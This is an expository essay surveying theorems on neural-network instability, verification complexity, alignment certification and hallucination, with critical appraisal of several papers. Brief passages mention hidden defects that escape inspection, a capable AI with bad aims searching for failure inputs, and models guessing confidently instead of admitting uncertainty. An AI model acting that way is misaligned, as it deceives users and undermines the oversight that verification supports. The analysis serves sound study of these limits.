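The main theorem of *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, final version 2025) is about ReLU networks that label inputs 0 or 1 and have a fixed *architecture*, meaning the number of layers and of units in each. For certain tasks and enough data, some network with that architecture very probably labels every training and test example correctly. But every network with that architecture gives a wrong answer very close to some of the examples, and the same tiny change to at most two input numbers can cause all these errors. Some network with a different architecture is both accurate and stable on the same data.

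The output of a ReLU network along any straight line of inputs consists of straight pieces, and the architecture limits their number. Suppose the correct label switches between 0 and 1 more times than this limit as one input number rises, while a second input number differs very slightly between the two labels. A network of the fixed size can fit all the examples by using the second number, but a tiny change to that number then makes its output wrong. A larger network could fit every switch using the first number alone. The second number plays the same role as the extra coordinate in Bubeck and colleagues' task, but here the obstacle is the network's size, so no training method can overcome it.

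For at least $q$ examples to be unstable, with probability at least $1-p$, the total number of training and test examples must be at least

$$C\max\left\{p^{-3},\ q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\right\},$$

where $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$ are the numbers of units in the hidden layers and $C$ is an unspecified constant. If $C$ is 1, then for a network with one hidden layer of 99 units, 1,000 examples are enough to make one of them unstable with 90% probability. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the theorem needs about $10^{45}$ examples. It therefore cannot explain why the large image classifiers in use today are unstable.

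The theorem also guarantees very little stability for the better network. With about 1,000 training examples and the same assumptions, the guarantee covers changes of up to about $10^{-16}$, far less than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The paper notes that the theorem does not rule out a cure for instability, but any cure for these tasks must let the size of the network depend on the data.

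A second theorem in the paper again concerns inexact data. For any randomised algorithm, there are training sets for which some network comes within a chosen margin of the lowest possible training error, but the algorithm often fails to compute such a network's outputs, even on the training examples. The probability that its error is close to 1/4 or more can be made arbitrarily close to one half. This theorem also needs more examples than the architecture can easily handle, about $3\times10^{30}$ for the ten-layer network above.

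### Networks that report their own uncertainty

*Interval Neural Networks* (2020) proposed a way to warn users when a trained network's answer is doubtful. The method adds two networks that give a lower and an upper limit for each number in the trained network's output. A wide interval indicates high uncertainty. In experiments, the method gave more consistent results than the two others it was compared with.

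However, finding the best pair of limiting networks can be impossible for the same reason as before. Suppose the training data contain two different images with the same measurements. The best interval for those measurements must be wide enough to include both images. If the measurements differ even slightly, the best pair of networks can give each image an interval of zero width. An algorithm that reads only approximate measurements cannot always tell whether they are equal or nearly equal. For some families of training data, no algorithm is guaranteed to approximate the best intervals beyond a certain accuracy, even if it starts from a perfectly trained prediction network.

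The computed intervals may be too narrow or too wide, and the user cannot always tell which. Intervals that are too narrow are usually more dangerous because they understate the uncertainty. A cautious designer can treat measurements as equal whenever they differ by less than the scanner's noise. This makes some intervals wider than necessary but avoids false certainty about pairs the scanner cannot tell apart.

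### How far the theorems reach

Like the hardness proofs for learning, these theorems show that no algorithm can succeed on every problem in a particular family, but an algorithm could still succeed on most of the problems that people meet. A network can also be useful without being close to the exact minimiser. A radiologist, for example, needs an image close to the patient's anatomy, and the minimiser is only a means of getting one.

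Colbrook replies that the formulas are standard, well-understood tools, chosen to avoid unnatural tasks. Computing their minimisers is also simpler than recovering the true image, so an impossibility proof for the simpler task is stronger. Bastounis and colleagues add that people in imaging and statistics want the minimiser, not just the lowest value of the formula. This is a good answer to the objection that any nearly optimal value is good enough, but it does not show that the missing digits matter to a radiologist.

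Bastounis and colleagues' own results suggest that the missing digits often don't matter. They studied a method that looks for the simplest image whose misfit to the measurements is at most $\eta$. Under standard conditions, the problem becomes non-computable at an accuracy between $\eta/2$ and a fixed multiple of $\eta$. The multiple is large, above 240 in their theorem, but errors proportional to the noise are normal in this field, and the researchers call the limit "perfectly acceptable".

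They also argue that non-computability "is not rare", because standard solvers often fail on random problems. Their experiments used one measurement and varying numbers of unknowns, and counted a solution as a success if it was correct to two digits. For one solver and uniformly distributed coefficients, they report that the success rate tends to zero as the number of unknowns grows. When the misfit must be zero, this is again a purchase problem with one supplier for each unknown, and the best two suppliers become harder to tell apart as the number of suppliers grows. But if the computer stores the coefficients exactly, a program can pick the largest one. The experiments are therefore better evidence about these solvers than about what every algorithm can do.

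The computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, shows that a general impossibility result may matter little in a particular case. The proof required answers to more than 50,000 yes-or-no questions about optimisation problems with approximate data. Bastounis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer all questions of this type. But none of the questions in the proof was borderline, and computers answered them quickly.

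## Proofs about checking a finished network

A network may be reliable even if no one can prove it. Anyone with a trained network's weights can calculate its output for a given input. Proving that the output is acceptable for every permitted input is much harder, because there are usually too many inputs to try one by one.

One way to check a trained network is to define the permitted inputs and the bad outputs with linear inequalities, then determine whether any permitted input leads to a bad output. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, and either recommends a turn or reports "clear of conflict". They proved, for example, that certain networks never report "clear of conflict" when the other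 aircraft is close and on a collision course.

### Each undecided unit can double the work

A ReLU unit is on if its weighted sum is positive, and otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming quickly finds the formula's largest output.

Consider a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and two hidden units, $A=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $B=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its output is $A+B$, which must never exceed 1.5. There are four cases:

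| Unit A | Unit B | Inputs in this case | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | $x$ above 0 | $x$ | 1 |
| Off | On | $x$ below 0 | $-x$ | 1 |
| Off | Off | $x=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| On | On | None | – | – |

The output never exceeds 1, so the network meets the requirement. The proof covers infinitely many inputs with only four cases.

A unit is undecided if it is on for some permitted inputs and off for others. With $k$ undecided units there are up to $2^k$ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which could give about $2\times10^{90}$ cases, but many combinations, such as the last one in the table, never occur. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. On the ten main properties, it never needed more than 69 nested splits.

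### Why checking is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a network can produce a bad output is NP-complete. They did this by turning any 3-SAT formula into a network. Each yes-or-no variable becomes an input, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the opposite of $x$ is $1-x$. For a condition with alternatives $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the network computes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

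which is 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up these results, and a total equal to the number of conditions counts as a bad output. A bad output is then possible exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast checker would solve 3-SAT fast.

The network also accepts fractions, however. If every input is 1/2, the alternatives in each condition add up to 1.5, and every formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added units to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that these units let some fractions through. Their replacement has the same shape as the two-unit example:

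$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)-\tfrac12.$$

This equals zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP. Membership in NP requires a short proof for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues had used the bad input itself as this proof, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are on, from which linear programming can find a bad input. Checking therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

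The problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the paper, proves hardness for networks made only of ReLU units.

Other requirements are equally hard to check. Regulators may require, for example, that a credit applicant's risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Wurm shows that checking this for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, as is checking that no bad output is possible. Wurm also shows that existing verifiers can check the requirement once someone has translated it into a suitable form.

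### Rice's theorem and deployed models

For programs in general, checking can be impossible, not just slow. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever prints a forbidden word. Take any program $P$, and write a new program that runs $P$ without showing its output and then prints the word. The new program prints the word if and only if $P$ stops, so the algorithm could tell whether any given program stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

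*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to idealised transformers, the type of network behind language models. Some transformers can carry out any computation if they have unlimited working space. But Agarwal notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to a deployed language model, because such a model has fixed numerical precision and can process only a fixed amount of text at once. A model that reads up to 100,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about $10^{500{,}000}$ possible inputs. An algorithm could in principle decide any property of the model's answers by trying every input, although no real computer could finish.

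For deployed models, the limit is therefore time rather than computability. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that even with fixed-precision arithmetic, checking networks is PSPACE-complete for requirements about the bits of the inputs and outputs. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists think it is larger than NP.

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program. People have proved that particular programs are correct.

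### Can a check be sound, complete and fast?

Agarwal argues that no check of an AI system's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended on every input, can be sound, complete and fast at once. A sound check never passes a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a fast one runs in polynomial time. Agarwal presents the computational and sampling parts of the argument as independent.

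The computational part follows from NP-completeness. If P ≠ NP, no sound and complete check of ReLU networks is always fast. Agarwal claims this for every alignment property that some networks have and others lack, which is too broad. One such property is answering a particular question correctly, and running the network once checks it. But the claim does hold for checks that must handle every linear requirement of the kind Katz and colleagues studied.

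The sampling part is meant to hold even if P = NP. A fast check can run the network on only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold $\theta$. The system counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. If a check tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give identical answers. A sound check has to reject the system with threshold 0.06, so Agarwal concludes that it also rejects the aligned one and is therefore not complete.

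This conclusion is correct for an outside tester who can only send inputs and see answers. But Agarwal defines a check as a procedure that receives the system, which includes $\theta$. The check can read $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. Two systems can give the same answers to every question asked and still get different verdicts, because their weights differ. The proof for the two-unit network also covered every input without running the network. If P equalled NP, a sound and complete check of ReLU networks against linear requirements would be fast, even over infinitely many inputs, so the sampling part would be false for anyone who has the weights.

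The argument therefore needs its computational part whenever the checker can read the weights, and that part rests on unproved assumptions and concerns only the worst case. Without the weights, testers have to rely on statistical estimates, and the sampling limit holds without any unproved assumption.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. A simple method that tracks the range of each number the network computes proved this for a smaller square with 49% of the area, but was inconclusive for larger ones. Agarwal takes this to confirm the sampling part, but the method uses the weights and does no sampling. It stopped at 49% because its bounds are loose. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so an exact check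 needs at most 529 small linear programs. The network was also right on only 95% of test points, so the property may be false for the full square.

### When the weights are uncertain

The results so far assume that the weights are known exactly. However, radiation or an attacker can flip bits in the memory that stores them, and analogue chips hold each weight only approximately. Wurm lets each weight lie anywhere in a given range and asks whether some choice of weights and some permitted input can together produce an unsafe output.

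This uncertainty makes checking much harder even for linear networks, whose units just pass on their weighted sums. Linear programming can check such a network in polynomial time if the weights are exact, but if they are uncertain, the problem is complete for ∃ℝ, as is training a ReLU network. Checking is hard for the same reason as training, because unknown weights multiply each other. If a signal of 1 passes through connections with unknown weights $p$ and $q$, it arrives as $pq$, and requiring the result to be 1 gives the equation $pq=1$. Wurm proves that equations like this, together with sums of unknowns, make the problem as hard as solving any system of polynomial equations and inequalities. The problem stays just as hard even if the ranges of the weights shrink in proportion to any fixed power of the network's size.

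The proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as image networks do when they apply one filter across a whole picture. Wurm leaves open the case in which every weight has its own range and appears only once. The unsafe outputs in the proof must also satisfy several equations exactly, whereas real safety limits usually exclude a whole range of values. Engineers already protect stored weights with spare copies and error-correcting codes, which may be more practical than verifying every possible fault.

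Random noise in the weights does not make checking easy either, so the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights. Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian about ReLU networks in which each weight has been changed by a small random amount. It shows that no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over these changes, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

### Certificates that cover only known examples

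In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) showed that perfect accuracy on training and test data does not guarantee stability. For a large family of data sources, there are two networks of the same shape that both label every training and test example correctly, but one is stable around all the examples while the other is unstable around nearly half of them. The weights of the two networks can be arbitrarily close.

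For example, suppose $x$ is 1 in every "yes" example and 0 in every "no" example. Network S computes $0.001x-0.0005$ and network U computes $0.001x-0.001$, and each answers "yes" if its result is at least zero. Both are always right, and their constants differ by only 0.0005. But U's boundary is at $x=1$, so any decrease from there changes its answer, while S's answer to either kind of example stays the same if $x$ changes by less than 0.5.

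In the theorem, the vulnerable examples lie at the corners of a many-dimensional cube, and the unstable network's boundary is the cube's surface. Almost any small random move from a corner leaves the cube and changes the network's answer. With 10,000 examples, the probability that at least 4,800 are unstable is above 99.9%.

Training error cannot distinguish the two networks, but a verifier can by checking a small region around each example. However, Bastounis and colleagues proved that, for some data sources, a network can be stable around all the training and test examples but unstable on a future input. With 20 input numbers, for example, the chance that an input is unstable could be about one in two million, so 10,000 examples would have a 99.5% chance of containing no unstable inputs. Such rare failures might be acceptable, but a certificate for the known examples does not show how rare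 they are.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden defects also provably escape every efficient inspection, even one that reads all the weights.

### What verifiers can prove

Practical verifiers avoid most of the $2^k$ cases by calculating bounds. In the two-unit example, $A$ and $B$ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove a limit of 1.5 because it allows $A$ and $B$ to both be 1, which cannot happen. A verifier that stopped here would return "unknown". If it splits the inputs at $x=0$, one unit is off in each half, so the sum is at most 1, which proves the limit.

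*Bound propagation* calculates such bounds layer by layer. The best verifiers use linear formulas as bounds instead of plain ranges, which keeps more information about how units depend on one another. They then split the problem where the bounds are still too loose, a method called *branch and bound*.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on 3,373 checks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108. A deliberately simple verifier, which searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits, settled 1,551.

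Progress since 2017 has been rapid. The original ACAS Xu checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 of them within a limit of about two minutes each. Results on other tasks varied:

| Network's task | Parameters | Requirement | Settled by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice in specified encounters | 186 of 186 |
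| Sentence classification for chatbots | 4,000 | Same class for a range of encoded rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Database and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Limited error, or output that rises with the input | 194 of 194 |
| Recognising images in 200 categories | 3.6 million | Same label after tiny changes to the pixels | 178 of 200 |
| Recognising images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after tiny changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

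A check counts as settled even if the network fails it. Of the 1,080 checks on the sentence classifiers, 662 ended in a counterexample. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and leading language models are more than a thousand times larger.

Even when networks are trained to be easy to verify, verifiers still fail to prove many of the correct labels robust. One such network correctly labels 83.5% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the label is correct and stays the same under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. For another 6.6%, it reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% of the images correctly, but only 35.5% have a proof for changes of that size.

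Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may fail when the network runs.

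The value of a proof also depends on how much of the real task its requirement covers. When a network has only five inputs, engineers can describe a whole class of dangerous aircraft encounters with a few inequalities, and a proof covers all of them. Nobody knows how to describe every photograph of a pedestrian this way, so proofs about image classifiers cover small changes to particular photographs. Each check of the sentence classifiers covers a box of numbers drawn around known rewordings of one sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it.

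## Whether hard-to-learn functions make errors unavoidable

None of the proofs so far shows that a particular network in use will fail. People sometimes draw that conclusion anyway, by an argument that runs as follows:

1. Some functions are so hard to learn that no efficient training method produces a good predictor for them.
2. Deployed networks receive requests whose correct answers depend on such functions.
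3. A deployed network must answer every request.
4. Therefore every deployed network gives some wrong answers.

The argument is valid, but the hardness proofs support only a weak form of the claim about hard functions. How often a system encounters such functions is an empirical question, and designers can often let a system decline to answer.

### Every learner fails somewhere

Under standard assumptions, for every efficient learner $L$ there is a target function $f$ that $L$ fails to learn. It is easy to misread this as the claim that some single function defeats every learner. In symbols, the theorems establish

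$$\forall L\ \exists f:\ L \text{ fails on } f \qquad\text{and not}\qquad \exists f\ \forall L:\ L \text{ fails on } f.$$

Even if every learner fails on some function, no single function makes every learner fail, because a learner can have any one function built in, such as a cipher with a particular key.

Ciphers come closer to supporting the stronger claim, because any given efficient learner fails for nearly every key. But extending this to X-rays or contracts would require showing that reading them is as hard as breaking a cipher.

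The same caution applies to the source of inputs. Many theorems show that every learner fails on some source, and the source can matter as much as the function. Gradient descent fails to learn parity when the inputs are random bits. If every input instead contains a single 1, the label shows whether the position of that 1 belongs to the hidden subset, so the same function is easy to learn.

Most hardness theorems are also asymptotic: they describe what happens as problems grow. Every polynomial-time learner fails beyond some problem size, but a deployed network works at one fixed size, which may be below that point. A parity function on 20 bits depends on one of only about a million possible subsets of those bits, and a computer can test all of them against 40 examples in seconds. The theorems do not specify the size at which a problem becomes hard in practice, so confidence in 128-bit keys,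 for example, comes from decades of failed attacks.

### A proof about human-like AI, and a reply

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, applied a hardness result directly to AI systems. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of how people behave in various situations and can use any machine learning method, present or future. The engineer has to find a program no longer than some limit $K$ that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable.

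The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives labelled strings from an unknown source and is promised that either a short, fast program labels every string correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling which is true is intractable. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would settle the question in the same way as the codebreaker's test with the sealed box.

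Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the errors of existing systems "cannot be contained to be small" and that, however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof addresses a different problem from Dr. Ingenia's. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on one source, human behaviour. The proof assumes a method that works on any source from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, including Hirahara's strings. It therefore shows that every method fails on some source, but not that human behaviour is such a source. Similarly, 3-SAT is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm solves all 3-SAT formulas that have at most two alternatives in each condition.

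Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work just as well if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. It would then show that no one can learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks have done so well since 2012. It would even show that no one can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

This reply seems decisive against the claim about existing systems. If human behaviour were a hard source in the theorem's sense, no trained system could predict it even slightly better than chance once situations became complex, but language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that strict tests expose differences between AI systems and people. They may be right, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still have learned a great deal about them.

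The theorem is also restricted to methods that return a program no longer than $K$, so a method that returned a longer program might succeed. The argument from ciphers does not have this restriction, but it needs a stronger assumption.

The proof might be repaired by choosing a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn, such as carrying out a cipher with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easy if the data include the written steps, as it does for parity with running totals. If the data leave out both the steps and the key, learning is hopeless, but few people would count guessing a secret key as human-like intelligence. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning from examples can produce human-like AI, so the question remains open.

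### How often hard requests arrive

Some deployed networks are asked to compute hard functions. For example, anyone can paste an encrypted message into a chatbot and ask what it means. A network that reads cheques hardly ever gets such a case, because people write cheques for other people to read. It is therefore useful to ask how often a network receives hard requests.

Suppose that a share $p$ of all requests are hard yes-or-no questions, that "yes" and "no" are equally common among them, and that the network does no better than chance on them. If its error rate on all other requests is $e$, its overall error rate is

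$$\frac p2+(1-p)\,e\ \ge\ \frac p2.$$

If one request in a million is hard and the network receives a billion requests a day, 1,000 of them are hard and the network gets about 500 wrong. A larger network or better training can't reduce that number as long as those requests stay hard and the network answers all of them. Its overall accuracy could still be 99.99995%.

The bound depends on the kind of question. If the correct answer to 900 of the day's 1,000 hard questions is "no", a network that always outputs "no" makes 100 errors a day. If users ask for a whole decrypted message instead of a yes or no, guesses are almost never right, so the network makes nearly 1,000 errors a day.

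So "errors are inevitable" can be true but uninformative, because inevitable errors may still be extremely rare. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) observes that a language model that gives every string some positive probability will produce falsehoods with positive probability. That probability could be one in a million or one in $10^{30}$. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the distinction between inevitable and frequent errors in its title.

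### Declining to answer

If the system can recognise hard requests, it can decline them, which researchers call abstention. A perfect recogniser would remove all 500 errors and decline only 1,000 requests in a billion. A real one will miss some hard requests and decline some ordinary ones. If it catches a share $r$ of the hard requests and wrongly declines a share $w$ of the others, the errors on hard requests fall to $(1-r)p/2$ of all requests, and the system declines

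$$rp+w(1-p)$$

of all requests. For the system above, this gives:

| Recogniser | Hard requests declined per day | Ordinary requests declined per day | Errors on hard requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Perfect | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly declines 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly declines 1 in a million | 990 | 1,000 | 5 |

Even a recogniser that wrongly declines only one ordinary request in 1,000 turns away about 2,000 ordinary requests for every error it prevents. When hard requests are this rare, the recogniser's usefulness depends almost entirely on its false-alarm rate.

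Some hard requests are easy to recognise from their form, such as most requests to decrypt a message without the key. In other cases the system can try the problem and check its own answer. For example, a 3-SAT solver can search for up to a minute, check that any solution it finds meets every condition before returning it, and otherwise return "unknown". Such a solver never gives a wrong answer, but it returns "unknown" more often as the formulas get harder.

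Recognizing which requests to decline can also be hard. No efficient program can tell the output of a secure pseudorandom generator from coin flips. If a system could safely answer requests about coin flips but not about generated strings, it would have to decline both. This would still prevent errors, but it could greatly reduce coverage.

### An impossible task can have an easy correct response

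A network that can't perform a task can still behave acceptably. Decrypting a message without its key is hard to learn, but replying "I can't decrypt this without the key" is easy to learn because the reply is the same for every such message. If the designers count that reply as correct, the network can learn to behave as they require without learning to decrypt.

A system that cannot compute the right answer does not always have a safe default. A mail filter that cannot determine whether encrypted attachments are harmful can hold them all back, which stops the harmful ones but delays legitimate ones. A self-driving car on a motorway has no equally safe default, since stopping can cause a crash. If the right action there depended on a hard-to-learn function, the car would sometimes have to guess, and hardness would add to the residual risk.

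Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a careful account of how hardness leads to false statements. They study a prompt that asks for the decryption of a message, where "I don't know" counts as a valid reply. Any language model can serve as a classifier of proposed answers. The classifier accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the classifier misjudges a share $u$ of a half-and-half mixture of right and wrong answers, and there are $M$ possible messages, then

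$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 2u-\frac{2}{M-1}-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the answers above the threshold and their probability in the training data. If the cipher is secure, the classifier does no better than chance, so $u$ is about one half and the first term is about 1.

Suppose the training data always contain the correct decryption. A model that guesses evenly among all messages has $\delta=0$, and the formula correctly implies that it is almost always wrong. A model that always replies "I don't know" puts all its probability on a reply that the training data never contain, so its $\delta$ is 1. The bound then drops below zero, and the model makes no errors.

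Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that such errors are inevitable only for *base models*, which are trained just to predict text. That training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large mismatch could lower its average loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can change this. To prove that a system need not state falsehoods, they describe a simple one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

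"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also lists causes of false statements that are unrelated to computational hardness. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that the model could learn. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Counting letters is computationally trivial, and DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, answered correctly.

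Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when they could decline to answer because of how developers score them. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. When "I don't know" earns no credit, guessing on a hard yes-or-no question still earns half a point on average. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With $t=0.9$ the deduction is 9 points, so a coin-flip guess loses 4 points on average and declining is the better choice.

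### The demand for near-zero risk

Perhaps even a tiny error rate is too high for a powerful system. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, builds an argument on this worry. Safety engineers often limit the acceptable frequency $F$ of accidents that kill $N$ people by a rule such as

$$F\cdot N^{\alpha}\le k,\qquad \alpha\ge 1,$$

so that worse accidents must be rarer. A more capable AI system could do more harm, so Yao argues that the acceptable error rate tends to zero as capability grows. Yao suggests a limit of one error in a billion operations for high-impact systems. At 1,000 decisions a second, even that would mean a catastrophic failure every 11.6 days, or about 31 a year.

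The direction of this argument is reasonable, but its numbers are not. Yao defines an error as any output that does harm, however slight, and a catastrophe as harm above a critical level, but the calculation treats every error as a catastrophe. If one error in a million were catastrophic, the same system would have a catastrophe about once in 32,000 years. The limit of zero is another asymptotic statement, so at any particular level of capability the rule allows some frequency above zero. Yao credits commercial aviation with "six nines" of safety, or about one failure in a million, a rate a thousand times the proposed limit.

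Yao then argues that near-zero error is out of reach. One reason Yao gives is that checking a network is coNP-complete, which Yao claims holds even if some errors are allowed. But the theorem requires the tolerance to be smaller than the lowest possible nonzero error rate. If the network takes 100 input bits and all inputs are equally likely, a single bad input gives an error rate of $2^{-100}$. The tolerance must be below that, so it permits no errors.

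Another reason given, that safe networks have "measure zero", is false in general. Measure zero would mean that weights chosen at random had no chance of giving a safe network. But if a network with one weight computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ for inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must never exceed 1, then every weight up to 1 is safe. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Training also does not pick weights at random.

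Yao also notes that there are $2^{2^m}$ yes-or-no functions of $m$ bits, so if exactly one is safe, it is a tiny fraction of the total. But a rare function can still be trivial to find. Yao's example of a safe function is the one that always outputs zero, which a network computes if all its weights are zero.

Yao's defence of worst-case analysis is better. An average failure rate describes performance on the inputs that arrive in ordinary use, but an attacker, or a capable AI system with bad aims, may search for inputs that cause failure. In the example above, an attacker could send only hard questions and raise $p$ from one in a million to 1. Declining to answer would still work against that attack, but not against an attacker who finds inputs that the network answers confidently and wrongly. For a system that people have a reason to attack, the relevant failure rate is the rate under such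 a search.

### Test sets that leave out the hard cases

*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) gives a reason to distrust tests that use a hard problem to determine whether a network's errors are unavoidable. Labelling examples of an NP-hard problem with an exact solver is slow, so developers often use a program that quickly generates examples with their correct labels. Yehuda and colleagues proved that, if NP and coNP are different classes, any such program leaves out part of the problem and the part it covers is easier.

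The proof uses the generator's random choices. Anyone with a record of the coin flips the generator made while producing an example can rerun the generator with the same flips and get the same example and label. The record is therefore a short proof that the label is correct, whether the label is "yes" or "no". If NP and coNP differ, no NP-hard problem has short proofs of the correct answer for all its inputs, so the generator cannot produce every input of such a problem.

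Yehuda and colleagues saw the effect in an experiment on database queries. The networks had to decide whether every result of one query must also be a result of another, whatever the database contains. For example, every customer in Paris with an overdue loan is also a customer in Paris. The general problem is NP-complete. The researchers labelled a small set of query pairs with an exact solver, then made 99 variants of each pair using changes that preserve the label. After 15 million training examples, the networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 new pairs generated in the same way.

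They then used the solver to label two fuller test sets. The first contained all 537 million pairs in which each query has two conditions. Accuracy fell on this set, even though a program that always answered "no" would have scored above 90%. Accuracy fell further on the second set, which contained 250,000 larger pairs and had a similar balance of "yes" and "no" answers to the training data. The networks had learned some feature of the way the examples were made.

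"Easier" here means only that the generated problem is not NP-hard. It can still be too hard to learn, since anyone with a cipher's key can quickly generate encrypted messages with their correct labels. The theorem also does not show that networks cannot learn NP-hard problems. Yehuda and colleagues note that many applications need only an easier part of a problem, and that the theorem does not cover methods that learn without labels. But a high score on generated examples does not show how well a network handles the cases the generator leaves out. Testing those requires collecting cases from another source and labeling them exactly, which is slow and may mean using a much smaller test set.

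## Experiments on unstable behaviour, and how it differs from hardness

Trained networks also fail on tasks that are easy to learn. Many of these failures are instabilities, meaning that the answer changes when nothing relevant in the question has changed. Engineers can eliminate variation between identical runs of a language model, but models still differ widely in how sensitive they are to rewording. Small deliberate changes to the input still cause image classifiers to make mistakes, and Go programs retrained to resist unusual play still lose to it.

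### Different answers to an identical prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical texts, but in practice the texts often differ.

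Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The company gave it the same request for information about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Both are correct, but the model continues from whatever it has already written, so one small difference leads to others.

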